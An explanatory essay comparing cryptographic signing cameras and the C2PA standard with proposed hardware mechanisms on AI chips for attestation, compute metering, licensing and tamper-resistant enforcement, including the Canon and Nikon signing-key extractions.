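# What Signing Cameras Teach About Governance Mechanisms Built into AI Chips

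## How a camera or a chip signs a claim that others can check

A signing camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each image as it takes it. Even someone who wasn't at the scene and has no reason to trust the photographer can use the signature to check which device produced the file and whether anyone has altered it since. Proposals for governing AI would give a similar ability to the chips that train and run AI models. An on-chip mechanism is a feature of an AI chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's location or use for governance. It would also sign its reports so that a regulator or a foreign government could check them.

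An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its state, or what it has recorded or run. The cryptography is nearly the same in cameras and AI chips. Governance mechanisms built into AI chips are mostly still proposals, but photographers have owned signing cameras for years, and we can learn from the ones that have failed in public.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

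A hash is a number of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns both a 30-megabyte photo and a one-line email into 256 bits. *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (Friedman, 1993), a NASA patent application for a signing camera, describes the two properties that matter: changing a single bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody can in practice work backwards from a given hash to a sensible file that has it. A hash alone doesn't protect a photo, because a forger who alters the photo can compute a new hash.

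The device has a key pair, which is two mathematically related numbers. The signing key stays inside the device, while anyone may have the public key. The device computes a signature from the hash and the signing key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the hash, but the public key does not help them produce a new signature.

Axis (2026), a Swedish maker of surveillance cameras, signs its cameras' operating system with RSA, a method that works with remainders. A example with small numbers shows how it works. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, let the signing key be 7, and suppose the file's hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the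 check fails. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it. To work out the secret 7, a forger has to split 33 into 3 × 11. This is easy for 33 but infeasible for the 2,048-bit numbers in real keys, which have about 617 decimal digits. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, but the elliptic-curve keys that Axis also gives its cameras depend on a different hard problem, so Friedman's claim that all public-key cryptography rests on factoring is too broad.

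The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is, because a forger can make his own key pair and use it to put a valid signature on a doctored picture. Friedman proposed that the manufacturer publish a list of every camera's public key and print each key on the camera body, where it could double as the serial number. Current devices use certificates instead. A certificate is a short file, signed by the maker or some other authority, that identifies a public key as belonging to a certain device. That authority has a certificate from a higher one, and the chain ends at a root, whose public key the verifier has to accept in advance. In Axis cameras, an intermediate authority signs the certificate containing the camera's serial number, and the Axis root signs the intermediate's certificate. A verifier who has the root key can check any Axis camera, including a newly made one.

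### One photo, from the sensor to the verifier

Most signing cameras now follow C2PA, a technical standard for signed records of an image's origin and edit history. The standard shares its name with the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

When a news photographer presses the shutter of such a camera, the sensor turns the incoming light into a grid of brightness values. Each point of the grid records only one colour, so the camera's processor estimates the other two (demosaicing), adjusts the tones and compresses the result into a viewable picture. It then hashes the picture. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, uses the term "assertions" for this hash and other statements about the image, such as the camera model and settings. The camera wraps the assertions into a claim and signs it. It then stores the whole bundle, called a manifest,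 in the image file together with the certificate.

The signing key sits in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that isolates keys and sensitive operations from the rest of the device. The main processor sends in data and gets a signature back, but the key never leaves the enclave. Google's Pixel 10 phones keep the key in a separate security chip, the Titan M2. Before the phone may sign anything, the Titan M2 generates a key pair and the phone must get a certificate from Google's certificate authority. The authority issues one only after receiving evidence that the phone is genuine, that it booted approved software, that the request comes from a trusted, registered camera app and that the key originated inside the security chip (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). The phone must therefore pass an attestation of its own software before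 it can attest to a photo, which makes it similar to the AI chip. Each key signs only one image, because two photos with the same public key would let a stranger link an anonymous picture to a named photographer.

When an editor receives the file, her software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and follows the certificates up to a root on its list of accepted roots. If even one bit of the picture has changed, the recomputed hash won't match the signed one.

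A signature protects the recorded time of capture from later changes, even if that time was wrong to begin with. Canon takes the time from the camera's internal clock and does not guarantee that it is right (Canon, 2026). The Pixel 10 has a clock in a secure environment, separate from the one the user can set, and synchronises this secure clock whenever the phone is online.

Apple (2026) objects to signing a picture after the camera has processed it, because an attacker who controls the operating system, or the connection from the sensor, may already have substituted another picture. Signing the sensor's raw values prevents this but leaves people with a file they cannot view. Apple's Reference Image mode, introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September, therefore signs in two stages. As Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*,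 each sensor makes its own key when it first starts up on the factory line, and Apple certifies only the public half. The sensor signs the raw pixels before they leave it. If the photographer later wants a viewable picture, the phone uploads this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do the minimum of processing and sign the result with Apple's own key.

Gregory, who has worked on trustworthy capture at the human rights organisation WITNESS for more than a decade and was briefed by Apple before the launch, considers this the most reliable way yet to show that a photo depicts reality. However, it also requires people to trust the servers. In *Apple Reference Image*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple's response that outside experts can examine the software that develops the photos.

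### The same steps in an AI chip

An AI chip records which software is loaded onto it, whereas a camera records an image. The chip does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that runs code in isolation and can attest to which code it loaded. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains to readers outside computer security how TEEs work.

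When a processor powers on, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and only after that can an application run, for instance one that serves an AI model. In a measured boot the hardware hashes each of these pieces and folds the hash into a special register. The usual rule is

M(new) = H( M(old) ‖ H(code) )

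where M is the content of the register, H is the hash function and ‖ means that one number follows the other. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a program that loads late cannot wipe out the trace of one that loaded early. The final content is called the measurement. It does the work that the hash of the image does in a camera.

To find out what the chip is running, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip puts the nonce, the measurement and the details of its hardware and firmware into a report and signs the report with an attestation key. Another secret, unique to the chip and fused into the silicon by the vendor, certifies that key, and a chain of certificates leads from there to the vendor's root. The verifier checks the signature and the chain, as the editor did. She also compares the measurement with the hash of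 the software she expects and checks that the report contains her nonce. Without the nonce check, the operator could collect an accurate report, load different software and keep sending the old report, whose signature would still be valid.

C2PA's document on attestation for its standard describes a signature that covers both the data an application supplies and measurements of the platform it runs on. The supplied data can be a nonce or the hash of a photo's claim, so the same mechanism can serve cameras and chips.

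Cameras need a way to prove that a picture is not older than it seems, but nobody sends them a random number before each shot. Apple's phones instead fetch a signed time token at regular intervals, on average every 15 minutes worldwide, and the sensor signs the latest token along with the pixels. As with a nonce, the phone could not have had the token earlier, so the photo must have been taken after the token was issued. A second token, fetched after the shot, gives the latest possible time. *An Authenticated Camera* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 1996) described a similar bracketing method, in which the camera exchanges messages with a base station before and after a series of images to fix the time and place.

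AI servers complicate attestation because the model runs mostly on graphics processors, and the TEE used to cover only the central processor. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre AI chip, has a confidential computing mode with its own identity, attestation key and certificate chain. The central processor's TEE fetches the H100's attestation report and can bundle it with its own. The two chips also encrypt the traffic between them.

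### Maker, holder and verifier

Each of these checks involves a maker who builds the device, a holder who physically has it, and a verifier who checks its signatures. For a news photo, the maker might be Canon, the holder a freelance photographer, and the verifier an agency's picture desk. For an AI chip, the maker might be NVIDIA, the holder the company that runs the data centre, and the verifier a regulator.

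Most digital signatures protect a secret whose owner wants it kept. Axis guards the key with which it signs software updates, because Axis would suffer if the key got out. With a signing camera or an attesting chip the situation is much worse. The key lies inside a box on the holder's desk, and the holder may be the very person who wants a false statement signed: a photographer with a faked atrocity, or an operator who has promised not to train a certain kind of model and is training it. Such a holder has time, tools and privacy, and the device has to keep its secret from him anyway. (Inspectors who leave sealed cameras in nuclear plants face the same situation.)

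Friedman saw this in 1993. His design put the key in a microprocessor whose contents nobody could read after it left the factory, and gave every camera a different key so that one broken camera would not discredit the rest. He also suggested that the manufacturer destroy its own copies of the keys. Starling Lab's *Secure Enclave Signing* (2022), which describes a prototype that paired a camera with a phone, states two conditions that are useful for both cameras and chips. The processor must never reveal the key, and it must sign only data that arrives by a predefined path. A device's holder who gets around either condition can obtain a valid signature on a false claim.

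The verifier also has to trust the maker. Friedman wrote that the credibility of the camera's output "becomes an extension of that of the manufacturer". This is usually acceptable for a newspaper buying pictures, but it may not be between states. A solution for states existed before the signing camera. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) summarizes nearly two decades of work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States on instruments that one country, the monitor, places on the territory of another, the host, to check whether the host keeps a treaty. Simmons assumed that both sides were deceitful. His scheme joins two or more authentication channels so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. The host can read all the data at any time, which matters to a government afraid of spying, and any forgery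 can be detected unless all the parties collude.

Simmons assumed, however, that the instrument was sound and that anyone cheating would have to forge, modify or retransmit its data. Today's cameras and AI chips also lack his arrangement, and their certificates instead trace back to a single maker or to an authority that relies on the maker. A government that suspects American chip companies of working with Washington learns little from a certificate chain that ends at one of them. Gloria Z, who is otherwise hopeful about TEEs for governance, thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware.

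### The C2PA standard and the cameras on sale in 2026

Friedman described his invention to engineers in November 1993, the same month as the patent application. In *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993), he presented it as existing technology applied to the "eroding credibility" of the photograph, with personal computers as the threat. The first camera with built-in C2PA signing, the Leica M11-P, came out thirty years later (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Leica Launches World's First Camera with Content Credentials*). Axios' *The fight against deepfakes expands to hardware* (October 2023) noted that Canon, Nikon and Sony had not yet followed.

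When many makers share a standard, verifiers need to know which roots to accept. C2PA introduced its official trust list with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). The coalition first maintained the list internally and later moved it into a public conformance programme. Companies submit their products' security design to the programme, and certificate authorities on the trust list issue certificates to the products that pass.

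The programme grades products by assurance level, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. There are two levels so far. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, by the certificate seller SSL.com, explains that Level 1 has more flexible requirements and Level 2 demands stricter, hardware-backed controls. The signing certificate records the level in a field that a verifier's software can read. An individual device may have a lower level than the maximum for its model. Google's Pixel Camera app has reached Level 2, and Lynch and Hanna wrote in September 2025 that no phone app outside Android could do so. In the same article, Google makes its guarantee conditional on the phone having current security patches.

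The table draws on the makers' pages and two surveys of the market, Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* and Oakley's *These are the best C2PA cameras that add Content Credentials*.

| Maker | Signing devices | Terms, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P, M11-D, SL3-S, SL3-P, Q3 Monochrom | Built in |
| Sony | Ten Alpha and Cinema Line models, among them the Alpha 1 II and Alpha 7 IV | Licence at $24.99 a year; open to individual photographers since 2 December |
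| Canon | EOS R1, EOS R5 Mark II | Paid activation; a service for news organisations that started in May |
| Google | Pixel 10 phones | Built in, for every photo from the Pixel Camera app |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro, iPhone 18 Pro Max | Opt-in mode with Apple's own system |
| Nikon | Z6III | Service suspended since 2025 after a security flaw |

The two surveys disagree about Fujifilm. Oakley lists the X-T50 and the GFX100S II as supporting C2PA, but Stout, writing in December, lists Fujifilm among the companies that have backed the standard without releasing anything.

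### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone or something with access to a particular key signed exactly these bytes. A valid chain of certificates adds an authority's statement of where that key belongs, for example in a Canon EOS R1. To conclude that this camera took this picture, the verifier must also assume that the key never left the camera, that the camera signs only data from its sensor, and that everyone along the chain issued certificates honestly and carefully.

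Even when all of that holds, the picture can still mislead. Friedman conceded that people would still lie with false perspectives and misleading captions, and a camera pointed at a screen will sign its photo of the screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* warns that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true. C2PA likewise does not judge whether the information in a record is good or bad.

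A missing signature proves even less, because most cameras do not sign and anyone can strip the record from a file. Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told Axios at the Leica launch that the company hoped signed images would become common enough to make people suspicious of unsigned ones. With chips, by contrast, a regulator could require a report from every chip on a register and treat a missing report as a breach, though only for the chips it knows about.

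For a chip, a valid attestation shows which code was in place when the TEE started, but not that the code is harmless. The measurement is only a hash of the code, so it is useful only to a verifier who can examine the software or trusts someone who has. Attestation also doesn't cover what happens to data outside the protected area. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who rents a TEE from Amazon's cloud to run a personal AI assistant. The attestation confirms that the right software is running, but the assistant relies on a language model on Anthropic's servers, so the software sends the user's prompts out of the TEE to another company, as its author intended.

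## What AI chips would be asked to report or enforce

Besides attestation of the loaded software, a regulator may want to know how much computation a chip has done, for which model and with which other chips, and may want a way to stop the chip. Most of the proposals go back to two American reports from 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes "verification", where a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licenses", without which the chip stops working. The other, by Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, also proposed licences, along with a limit on which chips may exchange data at high speed.

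Signing cameras offer verification only. No authority can stop one from taking pictures by withholding a licence, so photography has no experience with enforcement.

### Signed reports of a workload

A workload is the job a chip is running, such as training a model or answering users' questions with a finished one (inference). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that a signed report could include about a workload. The simplest is the total amount of computation. A report could also classify the workload, for instance as AI training rather than a climate simulation. The most demanding option is to describe the workload's content, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons or whether the developer ran a certain safety test.

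To report on content, the machine has to record everything that goes into a training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how one company, EQTY Lab, does this. Keys in the central processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software that the machine loads at the start. They also sign a session key, which signs all code and data that the machine loads later. An auditor with the complete logs can check the signatures and retrace the run.

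Complete logs would reveal the developer's trade secrets. Software inside the TEE could instead run the auditor's check and sign only the check's result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, rates this kind of attestation as still needing research. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that even a perfect version could not show whether the result of a computation was harmful.

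Classifying a job takes much less. The inputs are measurements such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chip's cores are, and the output is a label. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That figure applies to cloud data centres whose operators cooperate. As of April, no one had systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises training as something else.

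Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since run such a test on a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current with a coil outside the chip, fitted a monitor to permitted work only, and then tried five ways of hiding prohibited training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained hidden training. The measurement does not depend on a key inside the holder's chip, but the monitor can miss hidden training if the operator also trained a model while the permitted work was being recorded.

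### Adding up a training run

Regulators care about total computation because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer has extra duties. Developers supply these figures themselves, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them.

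Before a run starts, the holder of a metering chip would give the verifier the chip's public key. During the run, meters would count operations, clock cycles, memory transfers or energy, preferably under the control of a TEE, and the chip would then sign the totals. The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the cheapest basis for metering and also the weakest against a determined holder.

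Suppose an operator declares a training run on 8,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds, so at the end each chip signs a count of

4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The verifier checks 8,000 signatures, adds the counts and gets 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

Now suppose the operator has another 4,000 chips in the same building, which he has declared as inference chips but is using for the same training run. The true total is 12,000 × 1.04 × 10²¹, or about 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. All the signatures are valid and each chip's count is correct, but the reported total is too low because the operator left out these 4,000 chips.

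Petrie and Aarne propose that the counts travel with the data. A component they call an interlock sits on the path through which data enters and leaves the chip. It keeps a log L with one entry for each chip that could have contributed to the data at hand, and attaches the log to everything it sends. When it receives data with another log L′, it keeps the higher value for every source s:

L(s) ← max( L(s), L′(s) )

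The total is the sum of all entries. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. A single running tally would count A's work twice, for a total of 5,000.

In the example, if any of the 4,000 "inference" chips passes training results to the declared 8,000, it also passes on its log entry. That entry ends up in the finished model's signed certificate, and the verifier sees a total above the threshold. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips already exchange.

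An operator could still bring in the results of an earlier run as if they were fresh data from outside. Petrie and Aarne would have an auditor vouch for outside data or else make it wait. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. (Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays alone come to 27.)

This scheme has two gaps. It requires the interlock to count its chip's operations, which is the original metering problem, and a chip without an interlock has no log. Alternatives outside the chip share the second gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gathers evidence from a cluster's data traffic, so neither side has to trust the other's processor, but it leaves undeclared chips out of scope.

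### Limits on linking chips together

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. A government could therefore leave single chips and small groups alone and control only large clusters.

In the RAND report's version, the "fixed set", an installer assembles chips into a pod, and each chip exchanges data at high speed only with the others in its pod. The US Commerce Department has asked for comments on a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second to anything outside the pod, whereas NVLink, which links an H100 to neighbouring chips, carries 900 gigabytes per second. A fixed set makes it harder to replace broken chips, which operators of large clusters have to do all the time. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of every chip that tries to connect, and stops accepting connections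 at a number that only an authorised party, such as a regulator, can change.

Either version could simply report the layout of the cluster, which would help a verifier judge whether the operator has left chips out of the total. The idea is becoming less useful as a limit. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of a hundred. The survey found no analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

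### Offline licensing

An outsider signs the licence and the chip checks the signature, whereas a camera signs its photos for outsiders to check.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the most detailed early design. A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that specifies which chip it is for, how many clock cycles it allows and its own serial number. When the chip starts up, it first checks that its firmware is genuine and then looks for a licence in its memory. The licence must be for this chip, have a higher serial number than any the chip has used before, allow a sensible number of cycles and have a signature that matches the regulator's public key. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and works normally while the allowance counts down. At zero it halts, looks for another licence and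 does no computation if it finds none.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week. The scheme is called offline because the chip's owner can collect the licences and load them, so nobody needs to reach the chip over the internet.

The chip stores only the regulator's public key, not the secret signing key, so a holder who reads out its memory learns nothing that would help him forge a licence. This is a real advantage over the camera. But the holder has physical access to the meter, the record of used licences and the part that halts the chip, and Petrie concedes that his firmware version is open to physical attacks on them. He hopes such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

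In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that a firmware update might let existing chips support licensing within a year. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of their processors, is a commercial precedent. RAND's variant is less strict than Petrie's because an unlicensed chip still runs at 1% of its normal performance.

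*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the same idea from firmware into the circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip each control some essential function, such as routing data, and each needs its own licence. A block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so the chip is now the verifier in the nonce exchange. To run the chip without permission, someone has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

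Administering the licences would be a bigger task. Petrie's calculation of how rarely two random numbers coincide assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. On those assumptions, the authority would have to sign two billion licences a day.

Petrie wrote his first design for American export controls, but the same mechanism could serve a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "pause button" because governments or an international body could halt large training runs on chips already in use by declining to renew the chips' licences.

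### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A licence can only permit or stop a chip, and governments may not yet know what kinds of training they will want to rule out. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would leave the rules open to change. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) says that nobody should have a workable way to bypass the check without ruining the device, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

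*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", through which everything that enters or leaves the chip must pass. The guarantee processor takes this traffic and a set of agreed rules as inputs. In one version, the developer declares the operations that make up a job. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results to check that the AI chip performed the declared operations, compares the job with the rules and signs a certificate. The certificate might state that a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without giving the exact figure.

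Beyond reporting, flexHEG's guarantee processor can optionally block jobs that break the rules. The chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between could set those rules, and changing them could require signatures from, for example, five of seven governments. To make sure that chips receive the changes, the processor could block a chip unless its holder installs an update about every three months. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger deletion of the keys and, if the parties have chosen this, blow many tiny fuses on the AI chip. These sensors are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can destroy a chip remotely.

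The design also addresses the complaint that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. The guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip and contains no valuable trade secrets. Its designers could therefore publish the complete plans, and inspectors could check randomly chosen units against them.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that building it into AI chips would take longer. Changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier development. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the estimate appeared, the process would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Retrofitting existing servers would be faster, for instance by replacing the network card that connects them to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and colleagues are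 confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules.

### What changes when a device enforces

When Nikon suspended its signing service, Z6III owners still had a working camera, but an AI chip without a valid licence is useless or nearly useless until someone renews the licence.

Many more people would have a reason to defeat a chip that enforces a licence than a camera that signs photographs. Most photographers gain nothing by breaking their camera's signing function, because only someone who wants to pass off a false picture needs to. A licence that limits computation gives a motive to everyone who wants more than the regulator allows, including operators whose work is harmless.

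Enforcement also makes the device harder to protect, because an attacker who breaks a lock may not care who finds out, as long as the chip runs. A forged report has to stay secret, since a verifier who discovers the forgery will ignore the report and may impose a penalty. CNAS therefore separates covertly adversarial settings, in which the attacker fears discovery, from openly adversarial ones. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for verification that tampering with many devices leaves traces. For guarantees about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get around the rules.

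Mistakes also become more serious. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts, however rare on a single chip, could disrupt a cluster of thousands. If each chip's tamper sensor gives one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If an alarm only casts doubt on a report, an inspector has to investigate. If it halts the chip, it may interrupt a training run that involves all the others. If it blows the chip's fuses, the operator loses a tenth of the cluster's chips every year.

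Lawful users could also lose the use of chips that work properly. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key that signs licences, all the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. If the connection to the licensing authority failed, chips would stop as their licences ran out. He suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a last resort. Longer licences help lawful users through an outage, but they let a stolen chip run for longer.

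Enforcement would often depend on reports. CNAS suggests that a licence could lapse if a chip's user refuses a legally required verification, and Petrie and Aarne describe licences that would require supporting evidence from auditors. A false report would then get the operator a valid licence, and an honest operator could lose the use of his chips if a technical fault prevented his report from being verified.

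### How much of this exists

Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, is the most systematic account so far of what AI chips would be asked to report or enforce. It covers proposals from 2022 to 2026 and sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring (seven), verification (six) and enforcement (seven). It also rates each mechanism on a scale of technological readiness. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if functional prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and is "speculative" if nobody has shown a clear way to build it. Where sources disagree, the survey uses the more cautious rating.

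The summary table covers 20 mechanisms in 26 entries, because six mechanisms have both an easier and a harder variant. It lists eight entries as deployable, seven as near-term, eight as requiring R&D and three as speculative. None of the deployable entries requires a chip to sign or refuse anything. They are cloud providers' billing records, workload classification with cooperative operators, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, cloud providers' power to refuse customers, export controls, and legal reporting duties above a compute threshold.

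The on-chip mechanisms come out as follows. Location verification, which estimates where a chip is from the timing of its replies, does best.

| Mechanism | Input | Output | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation | Signed record of code and data | Signed statement about the job | Requires R&D |
| Metering | Counts of operations or clock cycles | Signed total | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking chips | Identities of connected chips | Report of the layout, or a blocked connection | Speculative on the chip |
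| Offline licensing | Regulator's signed licence, usage meter | Chip runs or stops | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Chip's data traffic, agreed rules | Signed certificate, or a blocked job | Requires R&D |
| Location verification | Timing of signed replies | Approximate location | Near-term in software |

These are one researcher's ratings of published documents, and a company or government may have made more progress in private. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which treats the subject as a chip design problem, also describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

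Current chips contain many of the parts these mechanisms would need. The H100 has a confidential computing mode, accepts only signed firmware, and blocks a return to older versions. Services can already make their operation depend on the chip's attestation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service in which the program that runs the language model starts only after a check of the GPU's attestation and confidential computing mode. This is a small case of enforcement, but the service's operator chose it and could offer another service without the check.

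Scale is one obstacle. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested it would add this in the next generation. Ansari repeated the limitation a year later but relied on their report, which is little evidence about the newest chips. A more lasting obstacle is that Nvidia designed these features to let companies rent computers in someone else's data centre without exposing their data. According to the RAND report, the features do not protect the GPU itself against physical attack. In the governance proposals, the possible attacker is the party that houses the GPU.

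## When the signing key is extracted from the device

On 30 November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sells password-recovery and forensic software, published several doctored pictures, including one of an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon. Canon's verification kit accepted them as unaltered photographs. ElcomSoft had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and could now sign anything. A signature made with an extracted key is identical to one the camera makes, so checking the signature cannot expose the forgery.

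### Canon and Nikon

Canon's Original Data Security system added a code to each picture, which customers could check with a smart card and special software. A correct code was supposed to show that nobody had altered the picture or its recorded time and place. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) lists the Associated Press as a user and says that Canon intended the system to protect photographic evidence.

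Computerworld reported that Dmitry Sklyarov, an analyst at ElcomSoft, had extracted keys for ten models, from the EOS 20D to the EOS 7D, and had defeated both the second and the third version of the system. A forger with one of these keys could claim that any digital image came straight from a Canon camera. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw affected every camera Canon had made with this feature. ElcomSoft considered the flaw impossible to fix.

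The company's chief executive, Vladimir Katalov, asked, "how do we know that others haven't been doing this for years?" Nobody could tell, which cast doubt on genuine pictures too. A spokeswoman for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service told Computerworld that if defence lawyers challenged such evidence, the court would hear the arguments and decide.

ElcomSoft said that about three months earlier it had tried several times to warn Canon and at first received no reply. Canon eventually posted a notice, *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, conceding that three of its kits could wrongly verify retouched images as authentic. The notice refers customers with questions to Canon's support centres but offers no fix. Japan's certification agency for IT products, IPA (2007), had certified the system with the EOS-1D Mark III at the second-lowest of seven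 assurance levels. It revoked the certification in July 2011, seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement.

By then Nikon had the same problem. ElcomSoft (2011) announced in April that it had extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera, and that the flaw existed in all nine current models with image authentication, including the D200 and the D3X. A forger could sign an edited photo or a computer-generated image. ElcomSoft contacted Nikon's American, European and Japanese branches and got no response. In July Nikon USA issued an advisory, which The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011) reproduces. In it, Nikon confirmed only that other websites had reported a vulnerability and offered no fix either.

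ElcomSoft had a commercial interest in publicity, and its announcements are immodest. But it put its forged pictures online, where anyone with the makers' software could test them, and Canon accepted the main point in its notice.

### One key for a whole product line

Canon's cameras did not use the public-key signatures that signing cameras use today. Canon's manual explains that the verification kit computes a code from the picture by the same method as the camera and compares the two results. The code is a message authentication code:

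t = HMAC(k, picture)

Here k is a secret key, t is the code stored with the picture, and HMAC is a procedure that combines a key with a hash. The verifier needs the same k to recompute t, so any device that can check a picture also holds the key needed to sign one. If every camera had its own key, each verification card would need a list of all the keys or a master key to derive them from. In the second version of the system, all cameras of the same model shared a 256-bit key.

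A shared key is only as safe as the least safe device that contains it. If each of N devices has a probability p of losing its key in a given year, independently of the others, the probability that the shared key gets out is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million cameras share one signing key, and each camera has a one-in-a-million chance per year of having it extracted, the chance that somebody extracts the key within a year is about 63%. With a separate key in each camera, somebody would still extract one key a year on average, but that key could sign only as the camera it came from. The maker could then revoke that camera's certificate without affecting the other 999,999 owners. Public-key signatures make separate keys practical because the verifier needs no secret.

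Giving each camera its own key mostly protects other photographers. It does little for the victim of a forged photo, since a forger needs only one camera, and nobody will revoke its certificate until someone suspects it. Even with separate keys, the second extraction can be easier than the first, because an attacker who has learned to exploit a weakness in one camera can exploit it in any other camera that shares it.

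Sklyarov advised Canon to compute the code in a dedicated processor that never reveals the key and to stop its cameras from running other people's software. Present-day cameras follow the first recommendation by using secure enclaves. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) called the second recommendation "silly" because it would lock out hobbyists who improve their cameras' firmware.

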